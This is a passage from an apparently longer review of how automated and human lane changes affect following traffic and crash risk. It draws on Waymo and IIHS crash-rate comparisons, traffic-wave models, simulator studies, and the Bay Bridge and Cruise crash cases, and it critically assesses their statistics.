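Here $z$ is the reversed gap time, and $\mu$ sets the distribution's location, $\sigma$ its spread and $\xi$ how quickly its tail decays. $G(z)$ is the probability that a lane change is no more dangerous than one with reversed gap time $z$. A crash corresponds to $z \geq 0$, so the estimated crash risk is $1-G(0)$. Wen and colleagues let $\mu$ depend on the follower's initial distance and the difference in speed.

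The result was 0.010 for Waymo's cars (95 per cent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.039) and 0.020 for human drivers (0.003 to 0.078). These intervals overlap substantially and don't support the paper's claim that the difference is significant.

The absolute figures are not believable either. At a risk of 0.020, someone who changed lanes ten times a day would crash every five days on average. The lane changes in the analysis should have included about five crashes, but Wen and colleagues mention none.

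Several things could explain this. The theory works best when each value is the extreme of many independent observations, but a lane change lasts a few seconds and each measurement is nearly the same as the one before. The researchers also counted any gap time below three seconds as extreme, which included 350 of the 358 lane changes. Most of the data therefore describe ordinary driving, and the estimate depends on the shape of the chosen curve beyond the data.

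The estimated risk depends heavily on the choice of curve. Wen and colleagues also fitted simpler versions in which $\mu$ is constant. These give a risk of 0.007 for human drivers and exactly zero for Waymo's cars, because the fitted tail ends before it reaches a crash. The simpler versions fit the data worse, and the one for Waymo's cars is unreliable because the fitting produced no standard errors. Even so, the method can give either one crash in a hundred lane changes or none, depending on the curve, so it is a poor basis for saying that automation halves the risk.

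A more basic problem is that the theory treats a crash as a more extreme near miss. That assumption is reasonable when a driver cuts in slightly too close, but it fails if a sensor does not detect a motorcycle, which can cause a crash without a series of near misses beforehand.

Extreme value theory also depends on accurate extremes, which Waymo's recordings may lack. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the recordings with video of driverless taxis that they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in 2023. Waymo's published data contained too few short following distances and too little abrupt braking. Waymo's processing is one likely cause, because it smooths each vehicle's path using measurements from before and after each moment.

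Zhang and colleagues compared 13 lane changes from Phoenix with 200 from the published data, and found that the Phoenix lane changes differed from the published ones more than the published ones differed from each other. The Phoenix sample is small, and some of the difference may come from newer software or different roads, since the published data predate 2021. If smoothing removed the sharpest braking from the data, it would have done so behind human drivers too, so it would not necessarily make Waymo's cars look better by comparison. It does make the data on the hardest braking less reliable for both.

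### Why both results can be true

Following vehicles can be steadier on average even if an automated vehicle occasionally cuts in hard, so one hard cut-in on Interstate 24 is little evidence about the average. Human drivers did not clearly do better than automated vehicles in either study.

Speed probably accounts for part of the contrast. Suppose a lane-changer leaves a one-second gap and the follower takes one second to react. In a city, a follower travelling at 15 m/s and closing at 3 m/s needs less than 0.4 m/s² of braking. On a motorway, a follower travelling at 30 m/s and closing at 10 m/s needs 2.5 m/s². The same lane-change rule could therefore disturb the traffic behind far more on a motorway than in a city.

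Supervision also differed, because only the Level 2 systems could rely on a driver to refuse a bad gap. Waymo's cars are also easy to recognise by their sensors. Chung and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people followed automated cars differently only when they could see that the cars were automated, so some drivers may have been more careful behind a Waymo.

The human drivers who changed lanes were not comparable either. Those in Nashville were safety drivers, who were sometimes hurrying to rejoin the other test cars, while those recorded by Waymo's cars were ordinary motorists.

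These studies leave out the lane changes that matter most for the motorway scene. Wen and colleagues set aside 40 highway lane changes by Waymo's cars because there were too few to analyse, and Chung and colleagues excluded lane changes with an average speed above 25 m/s (90 km/h). The Interstate 24 analysis does not yet cover the gaps chosen by cars D and E, whose systems can propose or start a lane change themselves. Roadside cameras recorded both cars in front of ordinary traffic, and Mattas and colleagues suggest using that footage next.

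### What the driver behind notices

The driver behind may feel unsafe even when speed stays steady. In *Analysis of Truck Driver Behavior to Design Different Lane Change Styles*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2020) measured the distances that 12 professional lorry drivers left when changing lanes in a simulator. They used the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these distances to build aggressive, medium and conservative automated styles, respectively. The same drivers then rated each style, both from inside the automated lorry and from the lorry behind it.

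The drivers rated the aggressive style 2.9 out of 5 for safety and the conservative style 3.8 when they were inside the automated vehicle. When they saw it from behind, with a 65-metre gap between the lorries in the target lane, they rated the aggressive style 3.6 and the conservative one 3.8, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This finding is less reassuring than it sounds. The three styles differed only in the gaps they accepted, and all moved sideways equally gently, taking about 7.6 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane. Only the aggressive style moved in when the gap was just 45 metres, so the drivers couldn't compare styles in the case most likely to bother them. Adaptive cruise control managed the following lorry's speed, so the drivers never had to decide whether to brake. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Wang and colleagues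 suggest that the steady traffic may have made the drivers pay less attention to the gap.

### A lane closure in a simulator

The Federal Highway Administration's *Lane-Change Response to Infrastructure Warning About Lane Closure* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which 96 people approached a blocked right-hand lane, with three other vehicles in the lane to their left. Half had a simulated Level 3 system that would change lanes for them. The researchers told all the participants that they were on their way to an important doctor's appointment.

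Twelve participants hit another vehicle while changing lanes. The odds of a collision were 84 per cent lower in the automated group (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 97 per cent), which is consistent with roughly two collisions in that group and ten in the other. The simulator and the imaginary appointment probably contributed to the high crash rate, so only the comparison between the groups is informative.

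Participants in the automated group started to change lanes 19 seconds later on average than the conventional drivers, finished the lane change 4.6 seconds faster and steered less smoothly. Of the 48 people with the system, 31 took over manually during the lane change. Their lane changes were still 4.0 seconds shorter than those of the conventional drivers, so the system's programmed steering cannot be the whole explanation. They may have hurried because they started late, close to the blocked lane.

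The Federal Highway Administration suggests that the automated group crashed less because its members more often moved in behind the three vehicles instead of between or ahead of them. If so, the benefit came from letting other traffic go first, which a patient human driver could also do. The participants sat in the car that was changing lanes, so the experiment did not measure how a driver behind them would have reacted.

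The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulator Study Found Participants Equipped with Level 3 Automation* (2025), a short official summary, gives the 84 per cent figure but leaves out the manual takeovers and the rougher steering. Someone who read only this could credit the system with lane changes that drivers mostly finished by hand.

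## How one lane change slows a line of vehicles

A slowdown that starts with the new follower can reach people who never saw the lane change. Whether it does depends mainly on the spare room between the vehicles behind and on whether each driver brakes more or less than the one in front.

### The delay from one vehicle to the next

Hou and colleagues time this disturbance with Newell's car-following rule, in which each driver repeats the path of the vehicle ahead, slightly later and slightly further back:

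$$x_j(t+\tau_j)=x_{j-1}(t)-d_j$$

Here $x_j$ is a vehicle's position and $x_{j-1}$ is the position of the vehicle ahead. $\tau_j$ is the driver's delay, and $d_j$ is the spacing the driver keeps at a standstill, including the length of a car. At a steady speed $v$, the spacing is $d_j+v\tau_j$.

If a lane of cars is travelling at 25 m/s, with a delay of 1.2 seconds and a standstill spacing of 7.5 metres, the cars are 37.5 metres apart, from front to front. A slowdown reaches each car 1.2 seconds after the one ahead, at a point 7.5 metres further back, so it moves backwards at 6.25 m/s (22.5 km/h). Waves recorded in freeway queues move at about 22 to 24 km/h. If the first follower slows 1.2 seconds after the cut-in, the fifth slows six seconds after the cut-in, when the lane-changer is 150 metres further on.

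The rule also gives the delay to each driver. The car that changes lanes eventually needs its own 37.5 metres, so in a full lane every driver behind it ends up 37.5 metres, or 1.5 seconds, further back than they would have been. But a driver who had been following at 80 metres can give up that space without slowing, so the disturbance ends there.

### Why a slowdown grows or fades

Under Newell's rule, each driver copies the slowdown exactly, so its size stays the same. Real drivers are less exact. Suppose the new follower slows by 2 m/s and each driver then slows 10 per cent more than the one ahead. The driver ten places further back slows by 5.2 m/s, and the driver 25 places back by 21.7 m/s, almost to a stop. This growth is called string instability. If each driver instead slows 10 per cent less than the one ahead, the driver ten places back slows by only 0.7 m/s.

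The size of the first disturbance may matter too. *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025) describes traffic that returns to a steady flow after a small disturbance but develops lasting stop-and-go waves if the disturbance exceeds a critical size. If real traffic behaves like this, one abrupt lane change could do more harm than many gentle ones.

Drivers can damp a disturbance by tolerating a short gap for a while, as they probably did on Interstate 24. Engineers call this relaxation. If the lane-changer enters the 37.5-metre space halfway along, the new follower is left 18.75 metres short of the usual spacing. To recover that distance in five seconds, the follower must average 3.75 m/s less than the lane-changer. Over 20 seconds, the difference is only about 0.9 m/s, and the next driver may only need to ease off the accelerator. *Passing rates to measure relaxation and impact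 of lane-changing in congestion* (Duret, Ahn and Buisson, 2010) presents a way to measure relaxation from the rate at which vehicles pass through a backward-moving wave.

Relaxation smooths traffic but puts the new follower at some risk. In this example, if the lane-changer is 4.5 metres long, the time gap starts at about 0.6 seconds.

Adaptive cruise control that quickly restores its set time gap loses this damping. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 human-driven cars in single file on a highway in Hefei, China, with a simulated line of cars controlled by a model of a commercial cruise-control system. In the run shown in the paper, at about 39 km/h, disturbances among the human drivers died out. In the simulation, small changes in the first car's speed grew into six bands of slow traffic.

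Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to spacing. Above roughly 24 km/h, the longest gaps human drivers left grew disproportionately with speed, giving them spare room to absorb a slowdown. In recordings, 22 commercial cruise-control systems kept a nearly constant time gap instead.

The direction of this result is plausible, since several earlier experiments also found stability problems with adaptive cruise control. Its size is doubtful because, even in the calmest scenario, the simulated cars had a root-mean-square acceleration of 6.2 m/s², close to continuous emergency braking, although the model limited its commands to 3 m/s². Human drivers did not always keep traffic smooth either. In the scenario with a strong disturbance, their cars spent 15 per cent of the time below 5 km/h, compared with 36 per cent for the simulated cars.

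A line of identical cars is also an extreme case. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, cite earlier work showing that a model can overestimate string instability if it treats varied traffic as uniform. They fitted the IDM to recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles and then simulated mixtures of the two. In most conditions, automated followers were more likely to amplify slow changes in speed, and the effect built up when they travelled in groups. However, automated vehicles increased flow at medium and high speeds but reduced it at low speeds.

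Neither study includes lane changes, but together they suggest that the slowdown from the same cut-in could fade in one line of vehicles and grow in another, depending on who or what controls the vehicles behind.

### Lane changes as a cause of traffic waves

In *Freeway traffic oscillations and vehicle lane-change maneuvers*, Ahn and Cassidy found that waves on multi-lane freeways formed when drivers squeezed in from neighbouring lanes. Further lane changes sometimes made the waves grow as they moved back through the queue. In *Formation and Spatial Evolution of Traffic Oscillations*, Ahn (2006) described the trigger as vehicles that entered fairly small gaps and briefly forced the drivers just behind to slow. Waves can also form in a single lane without any lane changes.

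A lane-changer can also leave road space unused ahead of it. Laval and Daganzo (2004) pointed out in *Multi-lane hybrid traffic flow model* that a vehicle coming from a slower lane needs time to accelerate. Until it reaches the speed of its new lane, it acts as a moving bottleneck. If it enters at 15 m/s and accelerates at 1 m/s² to match traffic at 25 m/s, it takes ten seconds and falls 50 metres further behind the vehicle ahead, which is more than enough room for another car in the earlier example.

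*Lane-changing in traffic streams* (Laval and Daganzo, 2006) describes a model that explains two things researchers had thought unrelated: the drop in the number of vehicles that get through a bottleneck once a queue forms, and the relation between a slow vehicle's speed and the amount of traffic that can get past it.

Laval, Cassidy and Daganzo (2007) describe observations at merges that fit this account. Lane changing increased as the flow out of the bottleneck fell, and the flow recovered when signals on the slip road limited the rate at which vehicles could join. These observations don't isolate the effect of lane changes, because the signals also changed the traffic entering the motorway.

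Lane changes can also relieve a slowdown. Patire's *Observations of lane changing patterns on an uphill expressway* found that early in the rush hour, drivers escaped slowdowns in two lanes by moving into a third with room, which kept the braking short. This stopped working later in the rush hour. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) gives lane changes a smaller role than Ahn and Cassidy do. It concludes from vehicle paths on a California freeway that waves form mostly among vehicles in the same lane, although a sudden lane change may start one.

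These waves raise the risk of crashes far behind the original lane change. Zheng, Ahn and Monsere (2010) found in *Impact of Traffic Oscillations on Freeway Crash Occurrences* that the likelihood of a rear-end crash rose by about 8 per cent for each unit increase in the standard deviation of speed. In congestion, this variation mattered more than the average state of the traffic.

### Measuring the effect of a single lane change

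Researchers need a long stretch of road to follow a disturbance through several vehicles. Hou and colleagues selected 228 voluntary lane changes by human drivers from recordings of three Japanese expressway sections, each between 1.6 and 2.7 kilometres long. They excluded any case in which a vehicle further back also moved into or between the two lanes within 50 seconds.

Drivers speed up and slow down all the time, so some will slow after a lane change for unrelated reasons. To account for this, Hou and colleagues used Newell's rule to estimate when the disturbance should reach each vehicle behind. Every half second, they compared how far that vehicle travelled with how far the vehicle ahead of the lane-changer travelled in that lane. They used the period before the expected arrival to set each vehicle's own normal range.

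They counted a vehicle as affected only if it later stayed outside this range for longer than it ever had before. They stopped searching along the lane when they reached two unaffected vehicles in a row.

To check the method, the researchers matched 150 of the lane changes with similar moments when nobody changed lanes. The method classed 79.8 per cent of following vehicles as affected after real lane changes and 31.5 per cent in these controls. That is a high false-positive rate, although an earlier method's was 87.9 per cent on the same controls.

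The table gives the averages for all 228 lane changes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Unsafe exposure is the share of time a vehicle spends with a time to collision of 4.5 seconds or less. The last two rows add up the changes for all the affected vehicles in a lane.

| | Target lane | Starting lane |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the disturbance | 23.8 s (21.9 to 25.6) | 25.0 s (23.3 to 26.7) |
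| Vehicles affected | 5.6 (5.1 to 6.1) | 5.3 (4.8 to 5.8) |
| Change in distance travelled | −10.8 m (−21.4 to −0.2) | +4.7 m (−6.4 to +15.9) |
| Change in unsafe exposure, in percentage points | +4.6 (+1.1 to +8.3) | +2.1 (−0.6 to +4.9) |

The count of 5.6 vehicles is probably too high. If ordinary fluctuations flagged as many vehicles after real lane changes as they did in the controls, the true average would be between three and five. The lower figure assumes that the lane change affected none of the vehicles flagged by chance, while the higher one assumes that it affected them as often as the rest.

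The 10.8 metres of lost travel average about two metres per affected vehicle, far less than the 37.5 metres in the full-lane example. Many drivers probably had more room than they needed, and the measure counts only changes beyond a vehicle's normal range. The first follower, the only one in the target lane that MOBIL includes, lost 2.1 metres, about a fifth of the total.

Drivers in the starting lane may speed up to close the gap. Traffic there gained 4.7 metres on average, but the gain is uncertain because the interval includes zero. Unsafe exposure may also rise in that lane, because a driver who closes a gap quickly has a shorter time to collision. The two lanes together lost 6.1 metres, with an interval from a loss of 20.9 metres to a gain of 9.8 metres, so it is unclear whether a typical lane change reduces the total distance traffic travels.

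Most lane changes had little effect on safety. The median change in unsafe exposure was zero in both lanes, and exposure in the target lane rose after only a quarter of the lane changes. The average increase therefore came from a minority of cases, as one would expect if suddenness matters. Hou and colleagues did not sort the lane changes by suddenness, so they did not test this explanation.

Excluding nearby lane changes also leaves out chain reactions, in which one lane change prompts another. *Exploring the stimulative effect on following drivers in a consecutive lane-change* (Gu, Li and Cen, 2022) examined 472 cases on German motorways in which one human driver followed another into the same lane within nine seconds. The share of second drivers who were going faster afterwards depended on which moments were compared, but it was at most 57 per cent. Some may have moved because the first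 driver did, and disturbed the target lane again for no benefit.

None of these figures describes automated lane changes. Waymo's 20-second recordings are shorter than the average disturbance in Japan, so they could not capture the full effect of an automated lane change.

### Applying the UN gap to automated vehicles

An automated vehicle that keeps the critical distance in UN Regulation 157 will reject many gaps that human drivers accept. Mattas, Albano and colleagues, in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow*, examined 7,832 lane changes by human drivers on German motorways. In 43 per cent of them, the vehicle behind in the new lane was closer than the regulation would allow for an automated lane change.

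At densities below 15 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, the share of close lane changes made no visible difference to the flow. In denser traffic, flow was lower where more than half of the lane changes were too close. In one recording, a cut-in made the vehicle behind it brake and started a traffic wave. But congestion also gives drivers a reason to take short gaps, and Mattas and colleagues leave open whether close lane changes cause congestion or result from it.

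They then simulated the most congested recording, a 434-metre section observed for about 20 minutes, and applied the UN distance to 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the vehicles. Average speed rose and density fell even when 20 per cent of vehicles had to obey the limit. The average number of lane changes stayed about the same, perhaps because smoother traffic left more gaps that were long enough.

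Close lane changes can slow traffic in the simulation, but this result doesn't show how much they slow it on a real road. Every vehicle used the same car-following model, the IDM, so the simulation isolates the effect of the lane-change rule but leaves out any tendency of automated followers to amplify a slowdown. The IDM also overreacts to close cut-ins, so removing them would help traffic more in the simulation than on the road.

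Mattas and colleagues calibrated the simulation to a single section of road and fixed the rate at which vehicles arrived. A wave moving back at 6.25 m/s would leave that section in about 70 seconds, so the results would exclude most of its effect on traffic further back. They also included only voluntary lane changes, which leaves out any queue behind a car stuck at an obstacle because it keeps rejecting gaps.

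### When human drivers cut in on cautious vehicles

A cautious automated vehicle may disturb traffic less when it changes lanes, but it may also attract cut-ins when it follows another vehicle. Song (2026) models human drivers who know that an automated vehicle will always yield, in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*. In the simulation, these drivers accepted a gap of 12 metres in front of an automated vehicle but wanted about 23 metres in front of a human driver. The extra cut-ins reduced the road's capacity, most severely when about 45 per cent of vehicles were automated.

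Much of this result follows from the model's assumptions. The model multiplies the human share of traffic by the automated share, and that product is always largest at 50 per cent. It also assumes that an aggressive cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds and an ordinary lane change for two, but Hou and colleagues measured an average of nearly 24 seconds for ordinary lane changes. Song had no field data on whether drivers exploit automated vehicles this way, so the model describes only a possible problem.

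Song's results and those of Mattas and colleagues can both be right. In the simulation by Mattas and colleagues, human drivers treat automated vehicles like any others, so the automated vehicles' caution only prevents close lane changes. In Song's model, the automated vehicles are the ones that have to brake. A fleet of automated vehicles could cause fewer disturbances with its own lane changes and still be disrupted more by other drivers' lane changes.

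### Lane changes planned with shared data

Vehicles that exchange their positions and speeds by radio can choose lanes before a slowdown reaches them. In *FORESEE*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that estimates each lane's speed from the slowest vehicle in the next 500 metres. It directs slower vehicles to the right and faster ones to the left, but only if neither the vehicle changing lanes nor the one behind it in the new lane would have to brake harder than 3 m/s².

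A simulation compared a cooperative lane-changing rule with MOBIL on a motorway with three lanes in each direction. At 20 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, vehicles averaged 91.7 km/h with the cooperative rule and 87.2 km/h with MOBIL, and they changed lanes less often with the cooperative rule. The higher speed was equivalent to 532 more vehicles an hour, or about 90 per lane if that total covers all six lanes. Average speeds were similar in very light traffic, where vehicles can move freely, and in very dense traffic, where there are few gaps to use.

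When Molina-Masegosa and colleagues lowered MOBIL's threshold for changing lanes, vehicles changed lanes more often but got no closer to the speeds their drivers wanted, and many soon returned to their original lane.

The largest benefit came when a stationary obstacle blocked the right-hand lane. Vehicles using the cooperative rule moved over well in advance, and the number stuck behind the obstacle fell to between a sixth and a quarter of what it was without the rule. In the motorway scene, if the van or a vehicle queuing behind it were transmitting with a 500-metre range, a car travelling at 90 km/h would get 20 seconds' notice, enough for a planned lane change instead of a swerve.

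The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new rule. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tuned the rule's settings for the traffic they simulated and gave it a stricter braking limit than the 4 m/s² they used for MOBIL, so some of the gain may not come from shared data. Their main results also assume that every vehicle is connected. When only half were connected, fast and slow vehicles were less separated by lane, and they do not report the resulting speeds.

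Connected vehicles may also have reason to change lanes more often. *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025) simulated vehicles that change lanes to follow other connected vehicles in a platoon. When few vehicles were connected, less than 10 per cent of the possible platooning took place without these lane changes. Each extra lane change can disturb the lane it enters, so joining a platoon benefits traffic as a whole only if the vehicles stay together long enough to make up for the disturbance.

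## What crash records show

Most slowdowns after a lane change end harmlessly. When a following driver cannot stop in time and crashes, the police, a court or a regulator may record the crash. But knowing which vehicle hit which does not establish whether the lane change caused it. Two crashes in San Francisco illustrate this.

### The Bay Bridge pile-up

Shortly after noon on 24 November 2022, a Tesla Model S was heading east through the Yerba Buena tunnel on the Bay Bridge at about 55 mph (25 m/s). It moved into the far left-hand lane, then braked abruptly to about 20 mph (9 m/s). These speeds come from the police report, as reported by a local television station and repeated in Jalopnik's *Tesla In Full-Self Driving Mode Caused 8 Car Pile-Up On Bay Bridge* (2022).

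The Intercept (2023) obtained surveillance footage of the crash. InsideEVs' *Here’s What Happened In The 8-Car Pileup In SF* describes the Tesla signaling, changing lanes and then stopping with nothing in front of it. Another vehicle hit the Tesla, and further collisions followed, involving eight vehicles in all.

Accounts of the injuries differ. SFist (2022) reports that nine people were injured, but also quotes an early television report that sixteen people, half of them under 18, received treatment at the scene for very minor injuries. The incident report that The Intercept obtained lists a two-year-old with a bruise and an abrasion to the head.

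The braking probably did more harm than the lane change. If the driver behind was also travelling at 55 mph, the gap was not closing when the Tesla moved in. By the time the Tesla had slowed to 20 mph, a driver who had not yet reacted would have been closing on it at 35 mph (16 m/s).

Such a stop can force each driver behind to brake harder than the one ahead. Suppose the Tesla braked to a standstill at 4 m/s², and that each driver behind it was following one second back and took 1.5 seconds to react to the car in front. To stop in time, the first follower would have to brake at 4.8 m/s², the second at 5.9, the third at 7.8 and the fourth at 11.5, which is more than an ordinary car can manage. Because each driver's reaction time is half a second longer than the following gap, each has less distance to stop in than the car ahead. Drivers who can see past the car in front can start braking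 sooner.

The Tesla's driver told police that Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, had malfunctioned. According to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, the police could not determine whether the software was on or whether the driver's statement was accurate. They concluded that the car had made an unsafe lane change and was slowing to a stop, and that the driver should have taken over if the software failed. Tesla did not respond to Reuters.

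NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, one of 41 involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems by InsideEVs' count. A special crash investigation examines a single crash in detail, while a defect investigation looks for a fault across a whole model or system.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers vehicles whose automation was active at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. Recent activation alone doesn't establish what the system did. In those 30 seconds, the system could start a lane change and the driver could then take over and brake, or the driver could start the lane change and the system could then brake.

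### The abandoned lane change on Oak Street

On the morning of 7 December 2017, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was testing an automated Chevrolet Bolt in heavy traffic on Oak Street, with a backup driver on board. According to Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*, the car began to move left from the centre of three lanes, but the gap it was entering shrank and it returned to the centre lane. There it collided with a motorcycle that had been passing on its right, and the rider, Oscar Nilsson, fell.

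Both sides agreed that the car had abandoned its lane change. According to The Kneeslider, a motorcycling site, they disagreed about where the motorcycle was when the car came back. Nilsson said in his lawsuit that he had been riding behind the car and had moved forward into the space it left when it swerved back into him. General Motors said the motorcycle had just ridden between two vehicles in the centre and right-hand lanes, then moved into the centre lane and glanced off the side of the car as it was re-centring itself in its lane.

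The difference affects who should have given way. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the duty to respond depends on whose movement removed the last safe margin. That was the car if Nilsson was already riding in the open space, or the motorcycle if it came in from the side and the car had never fully left the lane.

Either way, the car may have had little warning. A motorcycle six metres back and 3 m/s faster draws level in two seconds, about the time a car might need to start a lane change, detect that the gap ahead is shrinking and turn back. The car's check of the left-hand lane would not have helped Nilsson, and the car also needed to check the lane it was returning to.

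Nilsson sued in federal court, alleging neck and shoulder injuries and time off work. Law360's *Nilsson v. General Motors LLC* (2018) records that General Motors had agreed to settle by June 2018, less than five months after the case began. Because of the settlement, the court never decided which of the two accounts was correct or who was at fault.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

Researchers need a count of crashes and the distance driven to estimate how often automated lane changes lead to crashes, so two crashes alone are not enough. Waymo is the main operator that publishes both figures.

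The newest comparison is from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. Both counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. It covers about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the federal report of each crash and kept those that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 Waymo crashes to compare with police-reported crashes among human drivers. The comparison excludes freeways.

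| Crash type | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways, any injury (Waymo) | 0.04 | 0.25 | −82% (−91 to −69) |
| Front-to-rear, any injury (Waymo) | 0.32 | 0.62 | −48% (−58 to −36) |
| Sideswipe, police-reportable (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.77 | −77% (−88 to −55) |
| Striking another vehicle from behind, police-reportable (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% (−98 to −63) |
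| Struck from behind, police-reportable (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% (−65 to +3) |

(The rates and intervals in the first two rows come from Waymo's crash counts, using a standard Poisson calculation that treats the human benchmark as exact. Those counts are 12 sideways crashes against an expected 68, and 88 front-to-rear crashes against 169.)

The result for sideways crashes is the most relevant to lane changes. It is also the most convincing, because two teams using different methods both found a reduction of about four fifths. But the categories cover any sideways contact, including crashes in which another driver drifted into a Waymo that was staying in its lane. Three of the nine sideswipes that Teoh and colleagues counted involved vehicles going in opposite directions.

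The evidence about being struck from behind is weaker. The interval from Teoh and colleagues runs from a 65 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase. Waymo's larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but its front-to-rear figure combines striking with being struck. Because the cars rarely strike anyone from behind, the reduction in being struck is probably smaller than the 48 per cent in the table. According to ScienceBlog, an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found that Waymo's cars in Phoenix were struck from behind slightly more often than expected.

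Waymo also assumes that human drivers don't report 32 per cent of their injury crashes, and it raises the expected number of crashes to account for this. Without that correction, the expected number of front-to-rear injury crashes would fall from 169 to about 115, and the reduction would fall from 48 to 23 per cent. Some correction is reasonable, because Waymo has to report minor injuries that a human driver might not mention. Crashes in which an airbag opened need no such adjustment, and front-to-rear crashes of this kind were 41 per cent lower than expected (34 against 57).

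Empty cars could also lower the injury figures, because there are fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. The airbag results suggest that this isn't the main explanation for the low figures, since an airbag can open in an empty car.

The comparison with human drivers may still be uneven. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds give a new follower more time, as the earlier braking calculations showed. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, where the human figures also included Oakland and other nearby areas.

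None of these comparisons covers the motorway scene. Waymo says that its freeway mileage is still limited, and its benchmarks exclude freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) provides the first human crash rates specifically for freeways, so a comparison is now possible in principle, but it will need a great deal of driving. At the street rate of 0.25 sideways injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have 2.5 on average in ten million miles. A fleet that was no safer would still have about an 8 per cent chance of having none over that distance.

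### Who was changing lanes

Federal crash reports give some idea of how often the automated car was the one changing lanes. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents an NHTSA analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. Nearly all the vehicles were cars or other light vehicles, and about a fifth of those crashes were same-direction sideswipes or angled impacts.

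In 94 per cent of these sideways crashes, another vehicle struck the automated one. The automated vehicle was changing lanes in about 3 per cent of the crashes without a safety driver and 10 per cent of those with one, or roughly ten crashes in all. Vehicles without a safety driver were far more often stopped (43 per cent) or picking up a passenger (24 per cent).

Automated lane changes feature in few reported sideswipes, but this is a share of crashes, so it does not show how many crashes there were per thousand lane changes. The 10 per cent figure for cars with a safety driver is based on about three crashes, too few to show that a human supervisor made lane changes worse.

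The definition of a serious crash can reverse the result for sideswipes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types among automated and human-driven vehicles, using federal reports from every operator and a national sample of police-reported crashes. When a crash counted as serious if either vehicle was towed, same-direction sideswipes made up 2.2 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share was only 0.34 times as large when a crash counted as serious only if the other vehicle was towed.

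Operators tow automated vehicles for reasons besides damage. A scraped sensor may stop a car from driving itself, and someone then has to collect it. In the 2,450 crashes up to August 2026 that Jang compiled, only the automated vehicle needed a tow in 791, and the other vehicle needed one in 159.

### Why a rear strike does not identify the cause

Other drivers hit automated cars from behind far more often than automated cars hit them. In the federal data that Wiacek presented, the other vehicle struck the automated one in 97 per cent of 446 rear-end crashes. Jang cites a 2017 analysis by Favarò and colleagues that found a similar pattern in early crash reports to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Most of those crashes were rear strikes on the automated car, usually at or near zero speed.

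A rear strike on an automated car does not by itself show that automated cars brake or change lanes in ways that surprise people, or that the other drivers are simply to blame.

In 78 per cent of the rear strikes on driverless cars, the car was already stationary, and many of these cars were waiting at red lights or in traffic. A car that has been standing at a light for ten seconds gives the driver behind plenty of time to stop, even if it changed lanes a minute earlier. If an automated car hardly ever runs into others, rear strikes will make up almost all of its rear-end crashes, even if it is struck less often than a human driver would be.

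Jang found that in serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them (95 per cent interval 5 to 23). For human drivers the numbers are equal. Jang's method assumes that a vehicle gets hit in proportion to how much it drives. If abrupt manoeuvres by automated vehicles also provoked rear strikes, the ratio would fall even if the vehicles were no less likely to strike others. Jang found no sign of this, because automated vehicles were stationary in no greater a share of rear-end crashes than human-driven ones (52 against 65 per cent). That check can detect unusually frequent stopping, but it is much less suited to detecting a bad lane change by a moving car.

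A car can also be mainly responsible for a crash in which it was hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues examined 53 police-reportable front-to-rear crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from all operators. The automated vehicle struck another vehicle in three of them, but they judged it to be definitely or possibly the main contributor in seven. It may therefore have been the main contributor in at least four crashes in which it did not strike another vehicle. The study does not report how many of those followed a lane change.

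Rear-end totals are also too coarse to reveal a problem with lane changes. In Wang's national figures, rear-end collisions set off by a lane change were only about 3 per cent as common as ordinary rear-end crashes. If automated cars caused twice as many of these collisions per mile as human drivers do, their rear-end total would rise by about 3 per cent. The IIHS interval for being struck from behind spans 68 percentage points, so a doubling could easily go unnoticed.

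### Reading the narrative of a crash

To decide whether a lane change contributed, an analyst has to reconstruct the seconds before the impact. The operator's written narrative may give the necessary details:

- the lane the automated vehicle was in ten or twenty seconds earlier, and when it crossed the marking;
- whether the vehicle that hit it had been following it all along or was already in the target lane;
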